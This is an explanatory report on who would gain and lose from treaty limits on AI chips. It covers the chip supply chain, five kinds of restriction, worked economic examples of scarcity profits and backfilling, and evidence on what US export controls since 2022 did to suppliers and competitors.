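# Who gains from limits on AI chips, and how a treaty can share the gains and losses

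## The chip supply chain and the restrictions proposed for it

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, and the chips' number and speed largely determine a company's or country's compute, the computing capacity it can put into AI. Because very few firms can make AI chips, some researchers who fear catastrophic harm from advanced AI want governments to agree a treaty limiting how many chips factories may make, who may buy them, or what their owners may do with them. The United States already restricts sales to China and several other countries through export controls, which are national rules that forbid sales of listed goods to listed buyers or countries, or require a licence for them. No treaty limiting AI chips is in force, so predictions of how one would affect firms and countries have to rely on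 economics, the record of the export controls, older treaties about other goods, and published proposals, which are not equally good evidence.

### From design to data centre

The Californian company Nvidia designs the Blackwell processor but owns no factory that could make it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that Nvidia's chips made up 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google's 25.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. AMD, Amazon and the other major chipmakers supplied the remaining eighth or so. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres and rent them to other businesses.

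DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, counts individual chips instead. It expects makers to ship 15.8 million AI chips in 2026 and 26 million in 2027, with Nvidia accounting for only 33.1% of the 2027 total, as UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026) reported. The two estimates cover different years, but they also differ because counting chips gives a large Nvidia processor the same weight as a small custom one. China also has its own chip designers, led by Huawei and Cambricon. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect these two to gain most as Chinese buyers turn away from Nvidia and AMD.

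Nvidia sends the Blackwell design to TSMC of Taiwan, a foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC produces the logic die, the part that does the calculating. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took 72.5% of world foundry revenue, Samsung of South Korea 5.9% and SMIC of Shanghai 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share* (2026) puts TSMC's share at 73% for the first quarter. Both counts include all contract-made chips, even display drivers for televisions, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. For the most advanced logic chips, common estimates put its share at about 90%. Nvidia's competitors depend on the same plants, and TrendForce found that TSMC's production lines for AI processors were fully booked.

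China's three largest foundries, SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip, together had 8.5% of the market in that quarter, down from about 9.7% in 2022, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). Much of the capacity they have added since 2022 makes older kinds of chip.

SMIC is held back mainly by its lack of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon, and the EUV type, which makes the most advanced chips, comes only from ASML of the Netherlands. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship one to China. SMIC makes processors for Huawei with the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion type, which can still make fairly advanced chips, but with more passes over each wafer and more waste. Chipmakers also need equipment for other steps. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both Californian, lead in machines that lay down and etch thin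 films of material, and KLA, also Californian, leads in inspection. Tokyo Electron of Japan sells the equipment that coats wafers for printing and competes with the American companies in etching.

A processor as fast as a Blackwell would sit idle without memory fast enough to supply it with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the logic die, does this. Three firms make it in volume. SK Hynix of South Korea had 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). SK Hynix had held 64% a year earlier, so the three firms' shares can change quickly, but no fourth firm has joined them. CXMT, China's main memory maker, has no measurable share of the HBM market. It had 9% of the market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory that HBM makers stack, according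 to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

TSMC then mounts the logic dies and memory stacks on a base with wiring dense enough to connect them, a step called advanced packaging. Packaging capacity is also scarce. A DIGITIMES analyst quoted by UDN attributed Google's rise partly to its size, which lets it reserve Taiwanese fabrication and packaging capacity ahead of other cloud companies. There are fewer bottlenecks after packaging, because Foxconn, Wistron, Celestica and others can all build the chips into servers, which then go to data centre operators.

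| Step | Leading firms | Home of those firms | Chinese firms at the same step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | United States | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Logic fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung far behind | Taiwan, South Korea | SMIC; Hua Hong and Nexchip on older processes |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | None on the market; SMEE makes older types of machine |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | Naura, AMEC |
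| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT, so far in ordinary DRAM |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | JCET, Tongfu, mostly in simpler packaging |

A supplier country here means one whose firms control a step of chip production that others cannot soon replace. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan are all supplier countries. China has firms at nearly every step but leads at none, though it has leverage over the supply of raw materials. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban until late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

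### Five kinds of restriction

Proposals to limit chips differ mainly in where in the supply chain they act. The most familiar kind is a ban on sales to named countries. Under the American controls, the best chip that China may buy, and only under licence, is Nvidia's H200, from the generation before Blackwell, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A treaty could apply the same ban to states that have not joined. A firm in a banned country can still rent chips in somebody else's data centre to run its models. To restrict such renting, the US Commerce Department began in November 2026 to require licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and to make data centres report who rents their computing power, according to UDN.

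A production cap limits how many AI chips may be made in a year, regardless of who buys them. If a treaty froze output at the DIGITIMES estimate for 2026, makers would ship about ten million fewer chips in 2027 than the firm expects. The strictest cap is zero. For any higher cap, the drafters have to choose whether to count chips or computing power, and that choice would affect Nvidia and Google quite differently.

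Governments can also limit the tools used to make chips. This works slowly, because factories that already have their machines keep producing, but the effect lasts, because a plant can make new chips for much longer than the few years that an AI chip stays useful. That is a reason for a treaty to be stricter about tools than about chips, especially if negotiators worry that a member might build up an industry and then withdraw.

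A limit on use forbids certain work on chips, usually training models above an agreed amount of compute, without limiting the number of chips. Compliance is hard to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes locating the chips, setting aside the facilities that could not carry out a large training run, and then verifying that the remaining ones are not doing so. One of its preferred methods is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could exchange data freely within the group but send very little outside it. The group could still send written answers to users, but could not share the constant updates needed to train one model across many sites. The paper still judges the whole task difficult. One check, re-running a sample of a data centre's declared work, needs a computing site that both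 governments trust, and no such site exists.

The fifth kind of restriction allows sales only to monitored sites. Inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to confirm that none left. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could begin such inspections at once, provided they let the inspectors in. A less intrusive version would verify each chip's location by how quickly it responds to servers at known places, though anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the response. The draft agreement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, combines monitored sites with a ban on sales to non-parties, and most serious proposals also combine different kinds of restriction.

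### Gains, losses and the effect on a treaty

All five create the same problem. Firms and countries that control a scarce step in the supply chain may profit from the limit, and the limit may hold back countries that don't control one.

When a rule keeps the supply of chips below demand, buyers bid up the price and each chip earns more than it otherwise would. Economists call this extra profit quota rent, or more plainly, scarcity profit. The memory market of 2026 gives some idea of how large the effect can be, although no treaty caused it. IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026) reports that world DRAM revenue came close to $200 billion in the third quarter, 369% more than a year earlier, mainly because prices rose. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reports that revenue from flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, rose by around 400% in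 a year while the number of bits shipped rose by only 14%, so the average price per bit more than quadrupled. Demand from AI data centres had outgrown what the factories could supply, and the main new factories will not open until 2028.

The comparison with memory makers is limited because they sold slightly more than before at much higher prices, whereas a production cap might force a chipmaker to sell less. The chipmaker would then gain only if the higher price made up for the lost volume. However, a firm that loses a market may lose little while chips are short. DIGITIMES expects the November rule to have no effect on Nvidia's 2026 sales, because other customers will buy the chips, and it lowered its 2027 forecast by only 500,000 units.

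A ban on sales can also lead to backfilling, in which an unrestricted supplier takes sales that a restricted one had to give up. Huawei and Cambricon are well placed to do this. The American ban is only part of the reason customers switch suppliers, though. Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" from China even for the H200, which Nvidia may sell there under licence, and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips.

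The second part of the problem affects countries that buy chips but make none. They pay the higher prices that create scarcity profits and receive none of those profits. Even without a cap, some large buyers of Nvidia servers had already heard of price increases above 15%, according to Mint's *Nvidia's trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in*. If a treaty also allocated chips by how many each country had before, latecomers would stay behind, because a few countries, with the United States far ahead, already hold most of the world's compute. The November rule shows both parts of the problem on a small scale. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States from the new licences, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If that is right, an American cloud company can fill a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor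 needs.

Who gains and who loses matters for fairness, but also for a more practical reason, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A government that expects to lose can refuse to join, and if it has chip plants it can supply other states that refused. It can also join and later leave, or stay in and cheat by smuggling or hiding chips. The present controls suggest how strong the incentive to evade limits is. Nvidia reports that 2.2% of its revenue comes from customers in China, but the DIGITIMES analyst put China's real contribution at 15 to 25% of the company's data-centre business, once she added smuggled chips, data centres that Chinese firms built abroad and computing power that they rented remotely. This is one analyst's rough estimate, and much of the total was not cheating, because for years the rules did not cover renting. The estimate still implies that a great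 deal of compute reached a country that the controls were meant to keep short of it.

Suspicion does harm even if nobody cheats, because the argument that advanced AI endangers everyone is less persuasive when the government making it also stands to profit from a limit. When Bessent described what Washington and Beijing had agreed about AI risks, he added that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether a cap on chips was meant to reduce those risks or preserve that lead. Some of the technical literature raises the same doubt. Scher and Thiergart observe that export controls make monitoring easier because they concentrate AI chips under fewer governments whose cooperation a treaty would need. They are right, but that concentration is what the governments left out object to.

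### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have announced no negotiation over a limit on chips. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that Beijing confirmed both a day later and called the first the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the plan was to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to prevent misunderstandings.

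Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department announced its new rule. By Bessent's account, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. China's published summary of the meeting did not mention chips, HeadTopics reported, and its commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures against the rule. In an interview that week, Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two men expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the trade truce between their countries runs until 10 January 2027.

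## Estimating who gains and who loses

Predicting what a chip limit would do to a country takes four steps. The first is to list the firms and buyers along the supply chain, from toolmakers to the companies that rent out computing power, and where each is based. The second is to identify whose sales the rule restricts. A production cap restricts every chipmaker covered by the treaty, while an export ban restricts only sellers in the countries that adopt it. The third is to estimate how many fewer chips will be sold and how much the price will rise. The fourth is to trace the resulting gains and losses up the chain to the chipmakers' suppliers and down to the people who use the chips.

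The price estimate is the least reliable part. There is no past cap to learn from, so estimating how much prices would rise if fewer chips were sold is largely guesswork. The examples below therefore use invented figures, which keep the arithmetic easy and show which facts an analyst would need to find. They are not forecasts of what a real treaty would do.

### A cap on every chipmaker

Suppose the price of an AI chip, in thousands of dollars, is 60 − 4Q, where Q is the number of chips sold each year, in millions. Each extra million chips sold then lowers the price by $4,000. Each chip costs $10,000 to make. Before the treaty, makers sell 10 million chips a year at $20,000 each, earning a profit of $10,000 per chip, or $100 billion a year.

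A treaty now caps output at 7 million chips. The price rises to $32,000 (60 − 28 = 32, in thousands of dollars), and the makers earn $22,000 on each chip. Their profit rises by $54 billion to $154 billion, although they sell 30% fewer chips.

Economists measure buyers' benefit by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. With this demand line it equals 2Q², in billions of dollars, so it falls from $200 billion to $98 billion. Of the $102 billion that buyers lose, $84 billion is the extra $12,000 they pay for each of the 7 million chips they still buy. The other $18 billion is the surplus they lose on the 3 million chips they no longer buy. The $84 billion goes to the makers as scarcity profit, but they lose the $30 billion they used to earn on those 3 million chips, so their net gain is $54 billion. Makers and buyers together lose $48 billion.

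| Chips sold a year (millions) | Price ($ thousand) | Makers' profit ($ billion) | Buyers' surplus ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no cap) | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| 7 | 32 | 154 | 98 |
| 6.25 | 35 | 156 | 78 |
| 4 | 44 | 136 | 32 |
| 2.5 | 50 | 100 | 12.5 |

The makers would earn more if they all sold less, but competition keeps each from cutting output on its own. Ten million chips is what four equal makers would produce if each chose its own output and took the others' as given, an assumption that economists call Cournot competition. Each makes 2.5 million chips and earns $25 billion. If one maker alone cut its output by 250,000 chips, the price would rise to $21,000, but its profit would fall to $24.75 billion while each of the other three earned $27.5 billion. A cap forces all four to cut output together. Competition law would normally forbid them from agreeing to do this themselves.

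The gain also depends on how steeply the price rises as chips become scarcer. Suppose the price were 30 − Q instead. It would still be $20,000 at 10 million chips, but a cap of 7 million would raise it only to $23,000, and the makers' profit would fall to $91 billion. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. In general, a small cut in output raises the makers' combined profit only if this elasticity is lower than the price divided by the profit on each chip. At 10 million chips, the price is twice the profit per chip in both examples, so the threshold is 2. Elasticity is 0.5 with the first demand line and exactly 2 with the second. Makers with high margins are less likely to gain from a cap than makers with low margins, because they lose more on each chip they cannot sell.

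Now suppose there is only one maker. It already restricts output to 6.25 million chips, the quantity that maximizes its profit, at about $156 billion. A cap of 7 million does not affect it. A cap of 4 million raises the price to $44,000 but reduces profit to $136 billion. A single maker can never gain from a cap on its own output, since it could have chosen the lower output without one.

The real market lies somewhere between these cases, because Nvidia is dominant but has serious competitors. TSMC's fully booked production lines suggest that designers would have liked to sell more than they could. They may therefore already be selling less than the four makers in the example would, in which case a further cut is less likely to be profitable. Whether chipmakers have a financial reason to want a treaty also depends on how strict the cap is. The four makers come out ahead under any cap between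 2.5 million and 10 million, but a cap of 2 million would leave them with $84 billion and a cap of zero would leave them with nothing.

A treaty's gains and losses should also be measured against what would have happened without it, rather than against the year before. Suppose demand grows, so that the price in thousands of dollars is 80 − 4Q, where Q is millions of chips, and that new factories would have let makers sell 15 million chips at the old price of $20,000. A treaty instead freezes output at 10 million, and the price doubles to $40,000. Consumer surplus is $200 billion, the same as the year before, so buyers appear to have lost nothing, but without the freeze it would have been $450 billion. The makers' profit triples to $300 billion, but they would have earned $150 billion anyway, so the treaty accounts for only $150 billion of it. The market for AI chips is growing so fast that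 most of a freeze's effect comes from the growth it prevents.

### Money up and down the chain

Under the cap of 7 million, the makers no longer need wafers, memory and packaging for 3 million chips. At $10,000 a chip, their suppliers could lose as much as $30 billion of orders. A memory firm that can sell to phone makers instead will lose less than one whose factory makes only high-bandwidth memory. The cap may also change who can bargain for a high price. When high-bandwidth memory is the scarcest part of an AI chip, memory makers can claim much of the profit. Once a cap leaves their factories with spare capacity, permits to make chips become the scarcest input, and the profit shifts to the permit holders.

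Toolmakers fare worse than chipmakers. A toolmaker with $20 billion of annual sales might earn $14 billion from machines for expanding factories and $6 billion from replacements, parts and servicing. The cap ends expansion, so the toolmaker loses the $14 billion, or 70% of its revenue. The remaining $6 billion may also shrink, because factories built for 10 million chips now make 7 million and wear out fewer machines. Chipmakers gain an extra $54 billion under the same treaty, but a government whose firms make tools and no chips will see mostly the loss.

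Cloud companies pay more for new chips under a cap, but the chips they already own become more valuable. Suppose a large cloud company owns 2 million chips and buys 1 million more each year. The cap adds $12,000 to the price of each new chip, or $12 billion to the company's annual bill. If its older chips rise in value by half as much, or $6,000 each, it gains $12 billion on them in the first year, which offsets that year's added expense. A new company that buys 1 million chips and owns none pays the same extra $12 billion without an offsetting gain. Large buyers may therefore object less to a cap than their purchases suggest.

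A country's net gain or loss is the sum of its firms' gains and losses. Suppose one country is home to all the makers and buys 60% of the chips. Its makers gain $54 billion and its buyers lose about $61 billion, so it is $7 billion worse off, leaving aside suppliers and toolmakers. The rest of the world loses $41 billion. If the makers' country bought less than about 53% of the chips, it would gain overall. A country is therefore more likely to profit from a cap on output if it exports most of the capped goods it makes than if it uses most of them at home. The United States has the leading chip designers but also the largest buyers, so it could lose money from a cap even as its lead in computing capacity became harder to challenge.

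### A ban on one supplier out of two

An export ban works differently because customers can often buy elsewhere. Suppose toolmakers A and B, based in different countries, both sell to chip factories in a third. A's government bars it from that market, and A loses $10 billion a year in sales. B picks up $5 billion of those sales and local toolmakers pick up $2 billion, which is called backfilling. The remaining $3 billion of demand goes unmet because nobody else makes an equivalent machine.

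The ban has cost A $10 billion in sales but kept only $3 billion of tools out of the factories. A and its government will soon ask why B can keep selling. If B's government adopts the same ban, B loses the $5 billion along with whatever it sold there before. Local firms might then replace $3 billion of A's sales, leaving $7 billion unmet. The ban would hold the factories back more than twice as much, but it would also give local toolmakers more customers and more research money. An estimate for a single year can mislead in either direction because the split changes over time. In the first year, B may have no spare machines to sell, so most of the demand goes unmet, while five years later the local firms may have caught up.

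B may also be able to charge more now that A has gone. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a firm benefits when its competitors face higher costs, even if they stay in business. The paper models an industry with one dominant firm and many small ones, which take the market price as given and produce until one more unit would cost them as much as it earns. If their costs rise, they produce less, and the dominant firm can raise its price or sell more. It profits as long as the price it can get for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. Unlike a firm that undercuts its competitors to drive them out, it doesn't have to lose money first.

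In their model, if the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by roughly the increase in the small firms' cost per unit divided by 1 + e/(s × f), where e is the elasticity of demand, s is the small firms' share of the market, and f measures how readily they change their output when the price changes. For example, a treaty might require tamper-proof location hardware that adds $1,000 to the cost of each chip from the smaller makers. If they have 40% of the market, with e at 0.5 and f at 1, the price rises by about $440. A leader that can add the hardware for $200 then gains from the requirement. If demand were more responsive, with e at 2, the price would rise by only about $170 and the leader would lose. These figures are again invented, but a negotiator could make this comparison before agreeing to a technical standard.

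A firm can achieve the same thing by cutting off something its competitors need. *Exclusion and Antitrust* gives the example of Alcoa, which in 1914 allegedly signed contracts with electricity companies to withhold power from other American aluminium producers. Salop and Scheffman also discuss the retailer Broadway-Hale, which may have persuaded suppliers to stop selling to Klor's, a competing shop. They add that prices could have risen only if Klor's had been a significant competitor. A ban on selling high-bandwidth memory to a chip designer would work in much the same way, whatever its purpose. It would help the designer's competitors only where they sell to the same customers, so it would have little effect on their profits if they could not enter the designer's market anyway.

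Hviid and Olczak review this theory in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* and point out that most of it concerns costs that rise with output. Treaty inspections might instead impose fixed costs, such as a compliance office that costs the same whether a firm makes ten thousand chips or a million. Such costs would be easier for a large maker to bear and could drive a small one out of the market. Salop and Scheffman also found that higher costs for every firm could raise an industry's profits if demand was inelastic enough and barriers kept new firms out. A cap on the number of makers would be such a barrier.

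A limit on one firm sometimes helps both that firm and its rival. In *Trade Restrictions as Facilitating Practices* (1985, final version 1989), Krishna studied a domestic firm and a foreign firm that sell similar products and compete on price. A government limits the foreign firm to the amount it already sells. The domestic firm can then raise its price without losing many customers, because the foreign firm is not allowed to sell more. The foreign firm raises its price too, because it has less reason to undercut its rival when it could not meet the extra demand.

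In one of Krishna's numerical examples, both firms start with a price of 5. Under the limit, the foreign firm charges about 5.65, while the domestic firm varies its price between about 5.2 and 7 so that the foreign firm cannot predict it. The domestic firm's expected profit rises by around 9% and the foreign firm's by around 4%, all at the buyers' expense. The domestic firm sells slightly less on average, so the limit doesn't create work in its factories. Krishna suggested that the limits on Japanese car exports to the United States may have helped both Japanese and American carmakers.

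The result holds only if the limit is not too severe and firms compete on price. A tariff that cut imports by the same amount would not weaken competition in this way. In the chip market, a quota that let Nvidia keep selling its current number of chips to China could benefit both Nvidia and Huawei. A total ban would not benefit Nvidia in this way, because it would have no sales in China on which to earn a higher price.

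### Why companies might support a limit

In *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked why governments so often limit pollution directly when most economists preferred taxes. They answered, according to Yohe's comment of the same title, that regulated firms prefer limits on quantity and have the means to press that preference on politicians. A limit that makes each existing firm produce less raises the price they all receive, as the chip cap does in the first example, and if newcomers cannot get permission to produce, the higher price does not bring in new competitors. A tax adds to the firms' costs and leaves the market open to newcomers. A levy or an auction of permits could send the scarcity profit to governments instead of the firms. *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies* (Fullerton, 2001) makes the related point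 that policies can be equally efficient and still distribute the gains differently.

Buchanan and Tullock explained firms' preferences better than governments' choices. In *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997) observe that the two simply assumed the industry's preference would prevail. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins instead describe policy as the outcome of a political market, in which firms, environmental groups and others want different rules, and legislators weigh the support they would gain or lose by providing them.

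They give the American peanut programme as an example of a rule that survived because its benefits were concentrated. Between 1982 and 1987, quotas, import limits and price supports transferred an average of $255 million a year from consumers to producers and wasted a further $34 million. Each consumer lost $1.23 a year, too little to be worth complaining to Congress about, while each farmer gained $11,100. The politics of AI chips would be less one-sided. Many of the chips go to a small number of very large companies, which would notice a $12,000 increase in the price of each chip and have lobbyists of their own. The chipmakers could not count on the indifference that protected peanut farmers, although cloud companies that pass the cost on to millions of customers would spread the loss much more thinly.

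The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of how commercial and moral support for a rule can combine. While reviewing proposed American regulations in the 1970s, he was surprised to find that industry representatives sometimes worried he might get rid of costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he compared this with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold illegal alcohol while the legal shops were shut. Politicians could serve both groups while talking only about the Baptists.

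The details of a rule often divide the two groups. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), pointed out that bootleggers would not have supported a ban on Sunday drinking, because they wanted less competition but just as much drinking. Similarly, a treaty that caps chip output may raise a chipmaker's profit, but one that limits the training of large models lowers what buyers will pay for a chip. In the worked example, if every buyer were willing to pay $10,000 less per chip, the four makers would sell 8 million chips at $18,000 each, and their combined profit would fall from $100 billion to $64 billion. A maker that cared only about money would support the output cap and oppose the training limit, even if both reduced the danger equally.

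According to Yandle, bootleggers may be at work when a rule sets stricter requirements for new plants than for old ones, or has a grandfather clause exempting those already in the business. In a chip treaty, allocation by past output would deserve the same suspicion. A limit on output can also benefit existing producers without any such provision. In the early 1990s, rules to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than 5 million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to loggers. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices rose sharply, and its first-quarter earnings of $86.6 million were 81% higher than a year earlier. One company's results for one quarter can't show how much of the increase was due to the owl rules, but they illustrate how a company could benefit from a rule that reduces its own output if the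 rule also raises prices.

Governments can act like bootleggers too. Yandle thought the European Union did so when it resisted emissions trading under the Kyoto protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, because trading would have made compliance cheaper for the United States. He inferred the motive from who would benefit, which is weak evidence, since the Europeans might also have wanted Americans to cut emissions at home for its own sake. Similarly, if a limit on chips would enrich a company or preserve a country's lead, the danger may still be real and the limit's other supporters may still be sincere. But a negotiator then has a reason to look for a version of the limit that does as much for safety without the private gain.

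### What the arithmetic leaves out

The simple model assumes that every chip sells at the new price, but many buyers sign contracts long before delivery. Suppose that 5 million of the 7 million permitted chips are already under contract at $20,000. The makers earn $50 billion on those and $44 billion on the other 2 million, for a total of $94 billion, less than they earned before the cap. Until the contracts end, the buyers who signed them keep $60 billion of scarcity profit. The first firms to profit from a cap might therefore be cloud companies with large orders, which would receive chips worth $32,000 for $20,000. An analyst would need to know how long the contracts run and whether they let the seller raise the price.

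High prices also attract new producers. If a non-party begins making 1 million chips a year outside the cap, world output is 8 million, the price falls to $28,000, and the capped makers earn $126 billion instead of $154 billion. If it makes 2 million, the price falls to $24,000 and they earn $98 billion, slightly less than with no treaty, while the treaty achieves only a third of its intended cut. This assumes that the non-party's chips are as good as the others and sell in the same market. If its chips were worse, the capped makers would lose less. Even so, a fairly small amount of outside production can turn chipmakers who favoured a cap into opponents, and they would have the strongest commercial reason to want the non-party brought into the treaty.

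Buyers who cannot get chips will also try to manage without them, for example by writing software that does the same work on less hardware. Such software could lower the price of chips because buyers need fewer, or raise it because each chip becomes more useful and buyers think of more things to do with it. A country cut off by a ban may subsidize its own toolmakers, at a loss for years, until they can compete abroad. In the second example, if those firms later took $3 billion of A's sales in other countries, the ban would cost A $13 billion a year rather than $10 billion. A calculation that holds technology fixed leaves out all of these effects, which matter more the longer a treaty lasts.

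The largest omission is security. Consumer surplus is based on what buyers would pay for chips, so it leaves out any harm the chips might do to other people, and preventing that harm is the reason for the treaty. In the first example, the cap costs makers and buyers $48 billion a year between them. If the cap reduces the chance of a catastrophe by an amount worth more than that, the world is better off with it, even though buyers still lose $102 billion. Governments will not agree on what the reduction is worth, partly because they disagree about the danger and partly because each also cares about military advantage. A government might reject a treaty that made its companies richer because it would leave a rival with more computing power, or accept a loss of billions to prevent that. Negotiators can use financial estimates to see how much a treaty would cost each country, but they have to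 ask each government separately how much security it would expect in return.

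## What the export controls since 2022 did to firms and countries

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips, the tools for making advanced chips, and related technical support. It closed loopholes and added more tools in October 2023 and December 2024, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Some of the rules apply to all of China, and others to companies on the Entity List, a US register of foreign organisations that suppliers need a licence to sell to, which has included Huawei since 2019 and SMIC since 2020. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to some goods made abroad with American technology, but its provisions on chipmaking tools exempt 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which have narrower controls of their own. In 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200 under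 licence, and in November 2026 his administration moved to stop Chinese firms from renting better chips abroad. The United States set these rules on its own to stay ahead. China never agreed to them and does not get the benefits in return that a treaty would give it.

The export controls restrict who may buy chips and chipmaking tools, but they don't limit how many the world makes. Their effects can therefore show whether a ban costs sellers money and whether other firms win their customers, but not whether a production cap would raise profits by making chips scarce.

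### What American suppliers lost

The most careful measurement of losses to American suppliers comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024, revised February 2025). They collected the dates on which the US government added Chinese companies to its export control lists and used a commercial database to find those companies' American suppliers. Their share price analysis covers 156 suppliers and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022. In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5% further than the wider market would explain. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across all 156.

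To measure the effect on sales and jobs, they compared each supplier with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer. They followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% relative to the comparison firms, and their employment by 6.6%. Operating profit as a share of assets fell by about a quarter of its usual level. Banks also cut term loans to these suppliers and charged them higher interest.

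Some of the damage came from suppliers doing more than the law required. They ended 50 to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that Washington had not listed than comparison firms did. They also took on about 40% fewer new Chinese customers. (The paper's text gives 60 to 68%, but the coefficients in its table work out to 38 to 41%.) Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared these customers might be listed next, or might resell goods to a listed firm and leave the supplier liable. A treaty that made sellers responsible for what their customers did with chips could likewise cut off buyers that its drafters did not mean to restrict.

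The suppliers did not find enough new customers elsewhere, and their total number of customers fell by about 13%. Neither the number of American customers nor the share from Europe or allied countries in Asia rose significantly. This is worse than in the worked example of a ban, which counted A's lost sales in China but not any staff cuts A might also need to make.

However, the firms' capital spending did not fall significantly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis of thirty firms by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which found no harm to innovation. Both results count against the prediction that losing Chinese revenue would soon leave American firms short of money for research, although a small sample over a short period can't rule out a slower decline.

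These results are about the listing of individual companies, many of them in telecommunications and electronics, and the financial data end in 2022. The countrywide rules of October 2022 are harder to study this way because they affected all the leading American toolmakers at once, leaving no similar unaffected firms for comparison. Part of the fall in share prices may also reflect a more general loss of confidence. A follow-up study by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, found that mutual fund managers who held the affected shares responded by selling shares in firms that export to China.

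### Did foreign competitors gain?

Chinese companies replaced part of what they had lost. Crosignani and colleagues found that after a firm was listed, it formed about 50 to 60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than comparable firms did, and its total number of suppliers hardly changed. Revenue rose by about 14 to 17% at suppliers from US-allied countries that already sold to the listed firms. Across all such suppliers outside the United States, the increase was only about 3 to 5% and hard to distinguish from zero.

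So allied suppliers did backfill, but their operating profit as a share of assets did not measurably change. They may have earned little on the extra sales, or the data may be too noisy to show what they earned. Either way, an estimate that assumes a competitor makes its usual profit on every sale it picks up is probably too high.

The market for chipmaking tools allows a closer test, because Tokyo Electron and the American toolmakers sell similar machines under different rules. The US House Select Committee on the CCP obtained confidential sales data from the five largest toolmakers and published its findings in October 2025 in *Selling the Forges of the Future*. The report argues for much tighter controls, so the committee had reason to stress the gaps in the existing ones, but the figures come from the companies. In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold $786 million worth of equipment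 to Chinese firms that were on American restricted lists at the time, 56% (about $1 billion) less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold such firms $1.23 billion worth and ASML $2.98 billion. Together, these two companies' sales to restricted firms had more than tripled since 2022, rising by at least $2.8 billion.

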